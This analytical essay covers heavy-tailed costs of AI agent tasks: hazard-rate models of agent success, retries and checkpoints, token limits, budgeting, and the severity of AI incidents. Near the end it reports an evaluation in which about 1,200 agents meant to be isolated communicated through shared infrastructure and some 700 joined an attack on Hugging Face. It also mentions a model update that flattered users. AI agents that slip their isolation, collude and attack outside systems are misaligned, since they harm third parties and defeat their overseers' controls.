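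For an AI agent, suppose that task lengths are exponential with mean $m$, and that the agent's chance of success halves with every added length $h$, so that it succeeds at a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Long tasks are then exponentially rare, but the average number of attempts they need, $2^{t/h}$, grows exponentially too. The chance of success $q$ varies from task to task, and

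$$P(q < x) = P\big(T > h \log_2(1/x)\big) = x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{h}{m \ln 2},$$

where $T$ is the length of a random task. So $q$ has density $\alpha q^{\alpha-1}$. This is the same form as the density of stopping rates above, with attempts in place of tokens and $c = \alpha$. The number of attempts $N$ therefore has the tail

$$P(N > n) \approx \Gamma(\alpha+1)\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Its mean is infinite if $h$ is below about $0.69m$, and its variance if $h$ is below about $1.39m$. Asmussen and colleagues find the same index for the total time.

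If $h$ and $m$ are both one hour, for example, $\alpha$ is 1.44. The agent succeeds at 59% of tasks on the first attempt and needs 3.3 attempts per task on average. Only one task in 1,100 is longer than seven hours, but these tasks account for 12% of all attempts.

Heavier-tailed task lengths make the total time heavier-tailed, while heavier-tailed times to failure make it lighter-tailed. The tail of the total depends more on the balance between the two than on how heavy either one is. Asmussen and colleagues illustrate this with a special case in which task lengths and times to failure have the same distribution. The total time then has a tail index of 1, whatever that distribution is. A task fails more than $n$ times only if its length is the largest of $n+2$ independent draws from that distribution, which has probability $1/(n+2)$.

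An upper limit on task length makes the far end of the tail exponential. If no task is longer than $10h$, the hardest ones take 1,024 attempts on average, and the power law stops holding at around that number of attempts.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The halving rule comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that measures task length by how long a human takes and reports each agent's 50% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half of the time. He proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each human-minute of the task, however far they have got. This would make sense if tasks were chains of steps and one failed step ruined the whole attempt. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and it equals $h$. (It isn't the agent's running time.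 METR (2026) describes it as the amount of human labour that the agent can replace, and agents usually work much faster. So $h$ helps to determine the number of attempts but not what each attempt costs.)

A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be four to six times shorter, so agents do worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve instead,

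$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate at length $t$, $\lambda$ sets the scale, and $\kappa = 1$ gives back the constant hazard. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard declines with length. Hamilton's estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. The gap between METR's two horizons corresponds to a $\kappa$ between 0.63 and 0.82, which is consistent with this. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong and put the typical value at about 0.6.

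Hamilton's curve is a stretched exponential, not a power law, so success eventually falls faster than any power of task length. At long lengths it still falls much more slowly than under a constant hazard, which changes the tail of the number of attempts. The $k$-th moment of that number is now finite if the integral of $e^{-t/m}\,e^{k(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$ over task lengths is finite. With $\kappa$ below 1, the first factor eventually shrinks faster than the second grows, so every moment is finite. The tail falls roughly as $\exp(-c\,(\ln n)^{1/\kappa})$, which for $\kappa = 0.6$ is lighter than any power law but heavier than a lognormal.

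The next table compares the two hazard models for an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$, assuming that tasks of equal length are equally hard and that attempts are independent.

| Mean task length | Tail index, constant hazard | Average attempts, constant hazard | Average attempts, κ = 0.6 | More than 100 attempts, constant hazard | More than 100 attempts, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5h | 2.89 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 14 billion |
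| h | 1.44 | 3.26 | 2.02 | 1 in 610 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2h | 0.72 | infinite | 3.12 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 8,200 |

When most tasks are short, the two models give nearly the same average cost, though the declining-hazard model's is slightly higher. But their predictions about the rare expensive tasks differ greatly.

METR uses a log-logistic curve, $S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^{\beta})$, which predicts even higher success rates on long tasks. For a task of length $10h$, the average number of attempts needed is 1,024 under a constant hazard, about 16 under the Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$, and about 7 under the log-logistic with $\beta = 0.8$. Hamilton found the Weibull and log-logistic curves about equally good, with each fitting seven of the language models better. More data on long tasks would help distinguish them, but METR (2026) has only about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, while a task of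 length $10h$ for an agent with a four-hour horizon would take a human 40 hours.

### Hard tasks and unlucky attempts

The number of retries a task needs depends on the success rate of the task that failed, but the curve gives only the average over all tasks of one length, so even a perfectly measured curve wouldn't settle it. Ord made a related point in a 2025 footnote. If every task has a constant hazard but hazards differ between tasks, the average curve looks as if the hazard declined. The hardest tasks account for most of the failures at short lengths, so the successes at long lengths come from the easier ones.

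Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of at most 1, and any log-logistic curve with $\beta$ of at most 1, is an exact mixture of constant-hazard curves. Data on success by task length therefore cannot show that hazards decline within a task, no matter how much is collected.

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard and that the average success rate follows the Weibull curve with $\kappa = 0.6$. In Zhao's model, which assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at all lengths, the hazards must then follow a one-sided stable distribution with index 0.6. Among tasks exactly at the 50% horizon, about 13% would have a success rate below 1% per attempt, and nearly 7% would have a rate below one in a million. If each task is retried until it succeeds, the number of attempts has an infinite mean even when all tasks have the same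 length, and its tail falls only as $(\ln n)^{-0.6}$, more slowly than any power law.

The same success curve is therefore compatible with either finite moments of every order or an infinite mean. Which one holds depends on whether failures are mostly bad luck, which another attempt can fix, or mostly come from tasks that this agent can hardly do at all.

Repeated runs of the same task can help to distinguish differences in difficulty between tasks from a hazard that falls during a run. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that estimates the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which a single run succeeds half of the time. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, it would be 4 times shorter under a constant hazard and about 10 times shorter with $\kappa = 0.6$. Runs of the same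 task therefore agree with each other much more than they would if difficulty depended only on length, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

Zhao's own test compares the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed. It found no convincing sign of a declining hazard within tasks for any model. For the five strongest models in an earlier release of METR's data, the results suggested a rising hazard. Compounding errors could cause this, but so could tasks whose difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. In the newer release, this finding disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated. The test also assumes that runs are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. A shared technical fault could violate this assumption, and Zhao's check for this had little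 statistical power.

The evidence that tasks differ from each other is therefore stronger than the evidence that hazards decline within a task. This makes the finite moments in the table look too optimistic for an agent that retries without limit. The one-in-a-million figure is an extrapolation, though, and nobody could check it with a few runs per task. In practice, a company would give up on such tasks, and its average cost would depend heavily on how soon it did.

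### Why restarts help in search problems

Computer scientists found heavy-tailed run times well before language models, in programs that search for solutions to logic puzzles and scheduling problems. These programs try a partial solution, go back when it leads nowhere and try another. *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search* (Gomes, Selman and Crato, 1997) reported heavy-tailed run times and showed that random restarts, the standard remedy, can effectively eliminate the heavy tails. *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) extended the study of these run times.

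Researchers at first took the heavy tail as a sign that some problems were exceptionally hard, according to *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?*. But the 1997 work found the heavy tail in repeated runs on a single typical problem. An unlucky early choice can send the program into a huge region with no solutions. A run that has already taken longer than expected will probably take much longer still, so it is better to restart with new random choices.

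Suppose, for illustration, that the run time in minutes has $P(T > t) = 1/t$ for $t$ above 1. The mean is infinite, and one run in 60 takes over an hour. A program that restarts every three minutes succeeds within each attempt with probability 2/3. Its expected total time is

$$\frac{E[\min(T,3)]}{P(T \le 3)} = \frac{1 + \ln 3}{2/3} \approx 3.1 \text{ minutes},$$

and the chance of taking over an hour is $3^{-20}$, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

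*Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts are effective for all long-tailed run times, a broader class than power laws. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) studied a search program that uses neural networks to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that restarts cut the average run time on heavy-tailed puzzles by orders of magnitude.

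But each restart has to explore something new, so Gomes, Selman and Kautz developed a general method for adding controlled randomness to programs in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*. Restarts don't always help, though. In *Counting-Based Search* (2014), every method tested performed worse with restarts on one problem, the Market Split Problem.

In the retry model, an agent that starts over after a failure loses the steps it had already got right, and its task is just as long on the next attempt. A restart gets rid of the long run time in the search example because that time comes from the particular run, not the task. Long outputs caused by varying stopping rates are closer to the search case, provided that the same prompt could also have produced a short answer that was good enough.

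Saving progress reduces the expected work in the retry model. With a constant hazard and a task of length $10h$, an agent that notices failures at once and restarts from scratch each time does about $1{,}476h$ of work on average before it succeeds. If it saves a checkpoint after every $h$ of progress, the average falls to about $14.4h$. With these checkpoints, expected cost is roughly proportional to task length, so exponentially distributed task lengths no longer produce a power law.

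However, the gaps between checkpoints need to be short. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) finds that the expected time can still be infinite if the work before the first checkpoint has too heavy a tail compared with the time to failure. Checkpoints also help only if the saved work is correct, and an agent that doesn't notice a mistake will save it.

Real agents probably need both remedies. An agent should start over if it has chosen a hopeless approach, but go back to its last checkpoint if it makes a slip near the end of a good attempt. Neither remedy will help much with a task that the agent can't do.

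### Rereading a growing conversation

A language model doesn't remember earlier turns by itself, so an agent program typically sends it the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds $a$ tokens to the history, the model reads $a$ tokens on the first turn, $2a$ on the second and so on. After $N$ turns it has read

$$C = a\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2} \approx \frac{a N^2}{2}$$

tokens in total. If the number of turns has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, then

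$$P(C > x) \approx P\left(N > \sqrt{2x/a}\right) \propto x^{-\alpha/2},$$

so the tail index halves. An index of 3 for turns, with finite variance, becomes 1.5 for tokens, with infinite variance. A discount on tokens that the model has read before reduces this part of the bill but doesn't change the exponent.

If cost grows with the square of the number of turns, even a thin-tailed number of turns leads to heavy-tailed costs. The square of an exponential variable has the survival function $e^{-\lambda\sqrt{x}}$, the stretched exponential from the earlier table of four tails. According to that table, the longest 1% of tasks would account for 5.6% of all turns but 16.2% of tokens read.

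The quadratic growth can't continue forever, because a model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. Suppose this context limit is 200,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. The history is full after 100 turns, when the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. If the agent program then drops or summarises old material to make room, the model reads at most 200,000 tokens on each further turn. The total therefore grows linearly from then on, and its tail index gradually returns to that of the number of turns.

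With an index of 3 for turns, costs between about 110,000 and 10 million tokens (10 to 100 turns) look like a power law with index 1.5. An analyst with no data above this range could easily miss the bend and conclude that the variance is infinite, although it is finite. An agent reaches the linear range sooner if it summarises its history well before the limit.

The growing history can also make retries more expensive. If an agent starts each attempt in a new conversation, the costs of the attempts simply add up. If it keeps trying within one conversation, it rereads all its failed attempts each time, and the total cost grows as the square of their number until it reaches the context limit. In the constant-hazard example with $h = m$, this would lower the tail index from 1.44 to 0.72 up to that limit. Without a context limit, the expected cost would be infinite.

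## What do measured AI task costs show, and what do limits change?

Several 2026 studies measured how much output lengths and agent costs vary. None fitted a power-law tail index, so it is still unknown whether task costs would have infinite variance without a limit. But the studies report enough numbers to compare their data with standard distributions, and some recorded what happened when runs reached a token limit.

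### How much do answers to the same prompt vary?

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* took 1,000 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered each prompt 100 times. On average, the longest 10% of answers accounted for 35.7% of the total length. The next table compares this and other averages from the study with the exact values for three distributions.

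| Statistic | Measured | Exponential | Lognormal (s = 1) | Pareto (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total in top 10% | 35.7% | 33.0% | 38.9% | 46.4% |
| 90th percentile divided by median | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 99th percentile divided by median | 10.8 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 1.09 | 1 | 1.31 | infinite |

The top 10% share is only slightly higher than for an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed. The ratio at the 99th percentile is clearly higher than the exponential's and close to a lognormal's. The ratio at the 90th percentile is higher than for all three distributions, but this doesn't require a heavy tail. If a model gives a one-line reply to a prompt in 60% of runs and a full explanation in the rest, the ratio is large even if no answer is extremely long.

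The spread also depends on the kind of prompt. The 99th percentile was on average 6.9 times the median for code and structured output, and 16.5 times for conversation and role-play.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, found much less variation. They ran Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, another small open model, 16 times per prompt on maths, coding, long documents and chat. For a typical prompt, answers differed from the median length by an average of 16 to 43 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. The typical deviation was 11.5% to 18.2% of the median length.

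Wang and colleagues describe the answer lengths as consistent with a heavy tail and illustrate this with six prompts, each run 100 times. For each prompt, the longest answer was between 2.0 and 4.0 times the median. The longest of 100 draws from an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed, is about 7.5 times the median on average, so the lengths in these examples vary less than exponential draws. These examples are consistent with a lognormal with $s$ between about 0.3 and 0.6, in which a few long answers hardly affect the total.

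The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different mixes of prompts. Wang and colleagues also gave the models a fixed system prompt. In a separate test on 500 coding prompts, the system prompt usually shortened Qwen's answers and often reduced the variance in their length. So whoever writes the system prompt can control part of the spread in output length.

### Does the log-t distribution fit?

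The scheduling paper fitted six models to the 100 answer lengths for each prompt and counted how often each model passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level.

| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Prompts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-t | 3 | 93.1% |
| Log-t with ν = 3.5 | 2 | 90.6% |
| Lognormal | 2 | 60.3% |
| Gamma | 2 | 32.0% |
| Weibull | 2 | 19.0% |
| Exponential | 1 | 10.7% |

Here $\nu$ is the log-t's degrees of freedom, and a smaller $\nu$ gives a heavier tail. With $\nu$ fixed at 3.5, the log-t has as many parameters per prompt as the lognormal, so its advantage isn't just due to extra flexibility.

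The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is too lenient when the parameters are fitted to the same data being tested, so failures are more informative than passes. If every prompt had lognormal answer lengths, nearly all prompts would have passed the lognormal test, so the 40% that failed are good evidence that the lognormal doesn't fit every prompt. By the same reasoning, the log-t is probably wrong for some of the 6.9% of prompts that failed its test. A pass gives little information about the tail, because only about one answer in 100 lies above the 99th percentile and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance usually depends on the middle of the distribution.

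The choice of model matters because a log-t has no finite mean. Its survival function falls roughly as

$$P(X > x) \propto (\ln x)^{-\nu},$$

which is slower than any power of $x$. The scheduler in the paper needs an expected length for each request, so it censors the fitted distribution at the token limit and uses the mean of the censored distribution. The forecast therefore exists only because of the limit.

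At realistic limits, though, the infinite mean has a fairly small effect. Suppose the median answer is 200 tokens, $\nu$ is 3.5 and the scale of the logarithm is 0.5. The mean is then 266 tokens with a limit of 4,000, 316 with a limit of 100,000, about 430 with a limit of a million and about 870 with a limit of ten million. Most of the divergence comes from lengths that no one has observed and that the study gives no evidence about.

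In a test at 100 requests per second, the scheduler's average delay was 0.67 seconds per output token when it used the log-t and 1.63 seconds when it used the lognormal. This supports the log-t as a description of lengths up to the limit but doesn't show which tail would appear without the limit.

### The cost of coding agents

A chatbot answer takes one model call, but an agent makes many calls, and each one processes the history again. In tests by Bai and colleagues, the average coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and about 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. Averaged over models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens, out of 500, used about seven million more than the one that used the fewest.

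The factor of up to 30 between runs of the same problem is the largest ratio from 4,000 sets of four runs (eight models on 500 problems), so it can be far above the average of about 2. But if the costs of repeated runs were lognormal with the same spread for every problem, an average ratio of 2 would imply $s \approx 0.32$, and the largest of 4,000 ratios would be only 6 to 7. A ratio of 30 therefore suggests that some problems have a much wider spread than others, or that single runs occasionally go wrong and cost far more. A run that stopped almost immediately could also produce it.

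Bai and colleagues didn't fit a tail index to either kind of variation. Their chart of average cost by problem has a long right tail, but averaging over 32 runs per problem hides the most extreme single runs, which matter most for a tail estimate.

Human estimates of difficulty only partly predicted token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32. Among tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts, made after inspecting the code, weren't much better. They had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were systematically too low.

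Much of the extra spending was apparently wasted. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, models more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and none solved another 100. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2, an open model, used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably detect when a task is unsolvable and stop early.

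### Answers that never stop

Some very long outputs end in repetition that does no useful work. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran three models 30 times on each of 500 competition maths problems, with a limit of 65,536 tokens per answer. Llama-3.3-70B answers fairly directly, while NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B and Nemotron Super 49B reason at length before answering. Only 31 of the 45,000 answers reached the limit. In 25 of these, the last 4,096 tokens were an exact repeating pattern, and in four cases the pattern was a single token.

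Six of the 31 came from Llama. They were 0.04% of its 15,000 answers, but their share of the cost depends on how one measures cost:

- They contained 4.15% of the model's output tokens, which is the relevant share for a customer who pays by the token.
- They accounted for 60.2% of the sum of squared lengths. Each new token requires the model to process all the earlier ones again, so part of the computation grows with the square of the length. This sum ignores the costs that grow in proportion to length, and Chen didn't measure the computing time of each answer.
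- The last 11 answers to finish took up 39.65 minutes of a 73.6-minute run, including the time to load the model. The graphics processor was still running but had very little left to work on.

Capped answers made up a much smaller share of the total squared length for the other two models, at 11.4% for Nano and 12.8% for Super. These models' ordinary answers were long, so the capped answers differed less from them.

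Chen didn't fit a tail, but the published percentiles give rough local tail indices for each model across all 500 problems.

| Model | Median length | 99th percentile | Answers at the limit | Index, median to 99th percentile | Index, 99th percentile to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 463 | 2,039 | 6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 1,890 | 18,096 | 9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 2,249 | 22,804 | 16 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

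The index rises with length for the two Nemotron models, as it would for a lognormal, but falls from 2.6 to 0.9 for Llama. The last column is based on very few answers, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. The most likely explanation is that Llama produces mostly ordinary answers, which rarely get very long, and a few loops with almost no chance of ending. The loops' stopping rates resemble the persistently low ones in the power-law theorem for output length.

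A power law fitted to both kinds together would be misleading. If a fixed share of answers never stops, the average length grows in direct proportion to the limit, much faster than it would under the log-t. With a limit of a million tokens, six endless loops in 15,000 answers would raise Llama's average from about 630 tokens to about 1,000. That is an upper estimate, since five of Llama's long answers also repeated themselves but eventually stopped.

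Runaway answers can also be far more common than this. In Chen's trial of a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, two of eight answers reached the limit. The model's main run finished 4,354 answers within 12 minutes, then slowed to about 1.2 per minute. Chen stopped it after three hours with less than a third of the work done, so the published results exclude this model, which may have had the heaviest tail.

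In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) had several models attempt 100 hard programming problems five times each. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 128,000 output tokens in 150 of its 500 runs. Of those, 124 went on to reach 250,000, so only about 17% stopped between the two limits, which corresponds to a local tail index of about 0.3. With the 128,000-token limit in place, the runs that reached it produced about half of all the output tokens. In one run, the model repeated a single phrase 7,743 times.

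Other models in the same test behaved very differently. Two versions of GPT-5.6 never reached 128,000 tokens in 500 runs each, and Claude Fable 5 did so three times. So a tail index estimated for one model may be useless for another, even on the same tasks.

### What does a token limit cost in unfinished work?

Chen estimated the effect of stricter limits by cutting the recorded answers short and counting how many correct ones would have been lost.

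| Limit | Llama 70B: correct answers lost | Tokens saved | Nano 9B: correct answers lost | Tokens saved | Super 49B: correct answers lost | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.00% | 2.6% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 16,384 | 0.00% | 4.3% | 0.51% | 2.8% | 1.19% | 5.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.01% | 5.4% | 4.64% | 11.6% | 7.33% | 16.4% |

Halving the limit to 32,768 tokens would have removed almost none of any model's correct answers. A limit of 8,192 would also have removed almost none of Llama's, but about one in 14 of Super's. The right limit therefore depends on how long a model's correct answers are. Wrong answers were much longer than correct ones, with medians of 9,924 and 1,833 tokens for Nano, so a limit can remove a larger share of tokens than of correct answers.

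Gao and colleagues instead tested a higher limit. They ran Qwen3.8-27B with a limit of 250,000 tokens, then cut the recorded outputs at 128,000 to see what the lower limit would have produced. The higher limit raised the share of solved problems from 66.8% to 70.0% and the price of one pass through the 100 problems from $18.95 to $26.95. Each additional solved problem therefore cost about $2.50, compared with an average of $0.28 under the lower limit. The higher limit could still pay off if a solution is worth much more than $2.50.

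The gain was small partly because, in many of the runs that reached the limit, the model had already found a complete solution and kept rechecking it. A program that saves working solutions as they appear can recover some of them when a run reaches its limit.

A model normally gets no warning that the limit is near. Gao and colleagues explain that the usual setting, `max_tokens`, isn't part of the prompt, and the server stops the output when it reaches that many tokens. Anthropic offers a separate option, `task_budget`, which shows the model a budget. A model that can see its budget might finish with a partial answer instead of stopping mid-sentence, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

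### Why doesn't a limit on each call limit the whole task?

The main experiment by Gao and colleagues compared single calls with a program that splits each problem among several calls. One call plans the work, others carry it out, and each starts afresh with a short set of shared notes. The limit of 128,000 output tokens applied to each call. With this program, Qwen3.8-27B averaged about 186,000 output tokens per problem, above the limit for a single call, and the price of a pass rose from $18.95 to $47.82.

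The program also had a limit of ten rounds. If each round has one planning call and one working call, a problem can use at most about 23 calls, including those at the start and the end, or around three million output tokens. Without the limit on rounds, total token use would have no maximum, however strict the limit on each call, and the number of calls could give the total a power-law tail.

Limits on output tokens also don't cover much of what agents cost. In the coding tasks of Bai and colleagues, most of the expense came from input tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, rereading earlier text was the largest cost in every phase, even though that text was billed at a discount. To cap the cost of a task, a limit has to count input and output tokens across all of the task's calls, including failed attempts and work handed to other agents.

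Limits on single calls can still be very useful. In the managed version, 3.3% of calls reached 128,000 tokens, compared with 30% of the single calls, and the share of problems solved rose from 66.8% to 92.4%. The managed version solved the problem in 28 of the 35 cases where a single call ended without any code. Those 28 problems were clearly within the model's abilities, and a fresh start probably helped. But the program also divided problems into steps and checked solutions against sample tests, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the limit and the restarts.

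### A budget for 1,000 tasks

Suppose a company runs 1,000 independent tasks a month, and each task's cost follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 and $\alpha = 1.5$. The value of $\alpha$ is an assumption, because the studies above used fixed sets of prompts and problems, and none measured how spending is distributed across a company's real tasks or a provider's customers.

Without a limit, the expected total is $3,000. The chance that at least one task costs more than $x$ dollars is about $1000\,x^{-1.5}$, which is 1% at about $2,150. So in about one month in a hundred, a single task costs over 70% of the expected total for all 1,000 tasks.

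A limit of $100 per task lowers the expected monthly total to $2,800, with a standard deviation of about $170. On average, one of the month's 1,000 tasks reaches the limit, so 1,000 is also the crossover number for this limit. The company's total exceeds about $3,240 in one month in a hundred, compared with about $5,150 without the limit.

| Limit per task | Expected total | Standard deviation of total | Tasks cut off per month | Average saving per task cut off |
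|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,553 | $92 | 11 | $40 |
| $100 | $2,800 | $171 | 1 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $2,937 | $339 | 0.03 | $2,000 |
| None | $3,000 | infinite | 0 | none |

A $100 limit per task reduces expected spending by only 7%, and its main benefit is more predictable spending. But the company abandons about one task a month after spending $100 on it.

Whether this is a good trade depends on what a finished task is worth. Under this Pareto distribution, a task that has already cost $x$ dollars has a chance of about $1.5/x$ of finishing within the next dollar. If a finished task is worth $V$, another dollar is worth spending as long as $1.5V/x$ is above 1, so the best limit is $1.5V$, or $150 for a task worth $100. If costs were exponential, the chance of finishing would stay the same however much the company had spent, so a task worth starting would always be worth continuing.

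The company could also retry the tasks that reach the limit. If a high cost is due to bad luck in one run, each retry has a 99.9% chance of finishing within $100, and the expected cost of finishing all 1,000 tasks is $2,803, compared with $3,000 without a limit. But if the task itself needs $150 of work and each attempt starts from scratch, no retry will succeed, and automatic retries will keep spending $100 at a time. The company therefore needs a limit on total spending per task, including retries. In the data of Bai and colleagues, the costs of runs of the same problem usually differed by a factor of only about 2, so for coding agents like theirs a retry will probably cost a similar amount. A retry makes more sense when the agent got stuck repeating itself.

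If the company instead sets a monthly limit of $4,000 and no limit per task, it has about a 3% chance of reaching the monthly limit, most likely because of one very expensive task. Every other task still waiting that month would then stop too. If the company also keeps the $100 limit per task, the monthly total would have to be seven standard deviations above its mean to reach $4,000, so the monthly limit would almost never interrupt ordinary work.

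The monthly limit is still worth having because the calculation assumes that tasks are independent, and something like a change of model could affect all of them at once. With a $100 limit on each task, 1,000 tasks could then cost up to $100,000. If the company switched to a model that ran to the limit on a quarter of its tasks, those tasks alone would cost $25,000, but the monthly limit would stop the spending at $4,000. The figure of a quarter comes from two of eight trial answers, which is a tiny sample.

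## What do theory and incident records say about the severity of AI incidents?

Unlike task costs, which are recorded in tokens and dollars, AI incidents are mostly recorded in news stories, few of which state a loss. The case for heavy-tailed severity therefore rests partly on mechanisms that could produce a heavy tail, and partly on databases that rank incidents by severity without measuring it.

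### Harm per user times number of users

The exposure of an AI system is the number of people, systems or dollars that one failure can reach. If a failure does harm $H$ to each of $N$ users, its severity is $HN$. Suppose that $N$ has a power-law tail with index $\alpha$, and that $H$ is independent of $N$ and has a much thinner tail. Then for large $x$

$$P(HN > x) \approx E[H^{\alpha}]\,P(N > x),$$

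a result known as Breiman's lemma. Severity has the same tail index as exposure, and the harm per user changes only the multiplier. If $H$ has a power-law tail too, the smaller of the two indices determines the tail of the product.

The lemma requires the distribution of exposure across incidents, which can differ from the distribution across products. A few AI products plausibly have most of the users, much as a few cities have a large share of the population. Suppose that exposure $N$ has an index of 1.5 across products. If a product's incident rate grows as $N^{0.5}$, because more users find more ways to break it, the index across incidents falls to 1 and the mean becomes infinite. If the rate instead shrinks as $N^{-0.5}$, because large providers test more carefully, the index rises to 2. I know of no strong reason to expect one over the other.

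A failure also needn't harm everyone it could reach. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, separates a business's total exposure from the decisions a failure affects, the decisions that cause harm, and the incremental loss. The incremental loss is the loss with the AI system minus the loss without it, which can be negative if the system makes fewer costly mistakes than what it replaced.

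Severity can have a different tail index from exposure. If the number of harmed users grows only as the square root of exposure, an exposure index of 1.5 becomes a severity index of 3, and the variance of severity is finite. The number harmed has a thin tail if harms occur one after another and the provider stops the system after a fixed number of complaints. For example, if one harmed user in a hundred complains and the limit is ten complaints, about 1,000 users are harmed on average, whether the product has a million users or a billion. Heavy-tailed exposure is therefore a much better reason to expect heavy-tailed severity when a defect harms everyone at once or goes unnoticed for a long time. Such unnoticed defects may be common, since Trout and colleagues point out that failing agents often appear to be working while producing plausible but wrong outputs.

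### One defect in many deployments

Many AI products run on the same few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that the three largest model providers hold about 80% of the market, and that the three largest cloud providers supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents use. A change to one model can reach a huge number of people within days. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed it a week later after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced delusions.

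Shared defects make customers' losses strongly dependent on one another, but dependence alone doesn't create a power law, as in the earlier example of 100 customers with a common fault. If every defect reached all the customers of one of three equally large providers, every incident would affect about the same number of customers.

A power law can arise if defects occur at several levels, from one company's settings to a popular application, a model and a cloud service. Suppose defects at each level reach ten times as many deployments as defects at the level below, and are 20 times rarer. The chance that a defect reaches at least $10^k$ deployments is then $20^{-k}$, which is a power law in steps with index $\ln 20/\ln 10 \approx 1.3$. Each level contributes half as much expected harm as the one below it. If defects are only five times rarer at each level, the index is 0.7 and each level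 contributes twice as much as the one below, so the rarest failures account for most of the expected harm. The power law ends at the top level in both cases. Which case is closer to reality depends on how much rarer defects become from one level to the next, and I have seen no estimate of that.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) considers the failure of an upstream model, after which every insured company using the model could claim at the same time. The paper treats the maximum loss as unbounded because the number of such companies is large and growing. That number is finite on any given date, however, so the loss has a cap that rises as the number grows.

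According to Trout and colleagues, the dependence is weaker because each provider maintains several model families that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup from another provider ready. Backups help when a model stops working, but they do little when it keeps working and gives harmful answers that nobody notices.

Agent failures within a single company can also share a cause. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an evaluation OpenAI ran in July 2026 with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated through shared infrastructure, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that the main participant was an internal OpenAI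 model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

If 1,200 agents had each decided independently whether to attack, with a 1% probability of doing so, between 2 and 22 would almost certainly have attacked. A forecast that assumed independence would have given 700 attackers a probability of practically zero. An incident database should also record the attack as one incident, since 700 separate entries would hide its size. But a single incident, however large, is very little evidence for estimating a tail index.

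### Perrier's threshold model

Damage might also jump when some quantity crosses a threshold. Perrier models this with catastrophe theory, which studies systems whose stable state changes suddenly as a parameter changes smoothly. The parameter $\theta$ varies at random and could represent computing power, an agent's autonomy or the intensity of attacks. (Perrier writes it as $\alpha$, which would clash with the tail index.) The loss $Y$ is zero if $\theta$ is below a threshold $\theta_c$. The central theorem assumes that for large $y$

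$$P(Y > y) = P(\theta \ge \theta_c + \eta(y)),$$

where $\eta(y)$ shrinks to zero as $y$ grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the chance of crossing the threshold.

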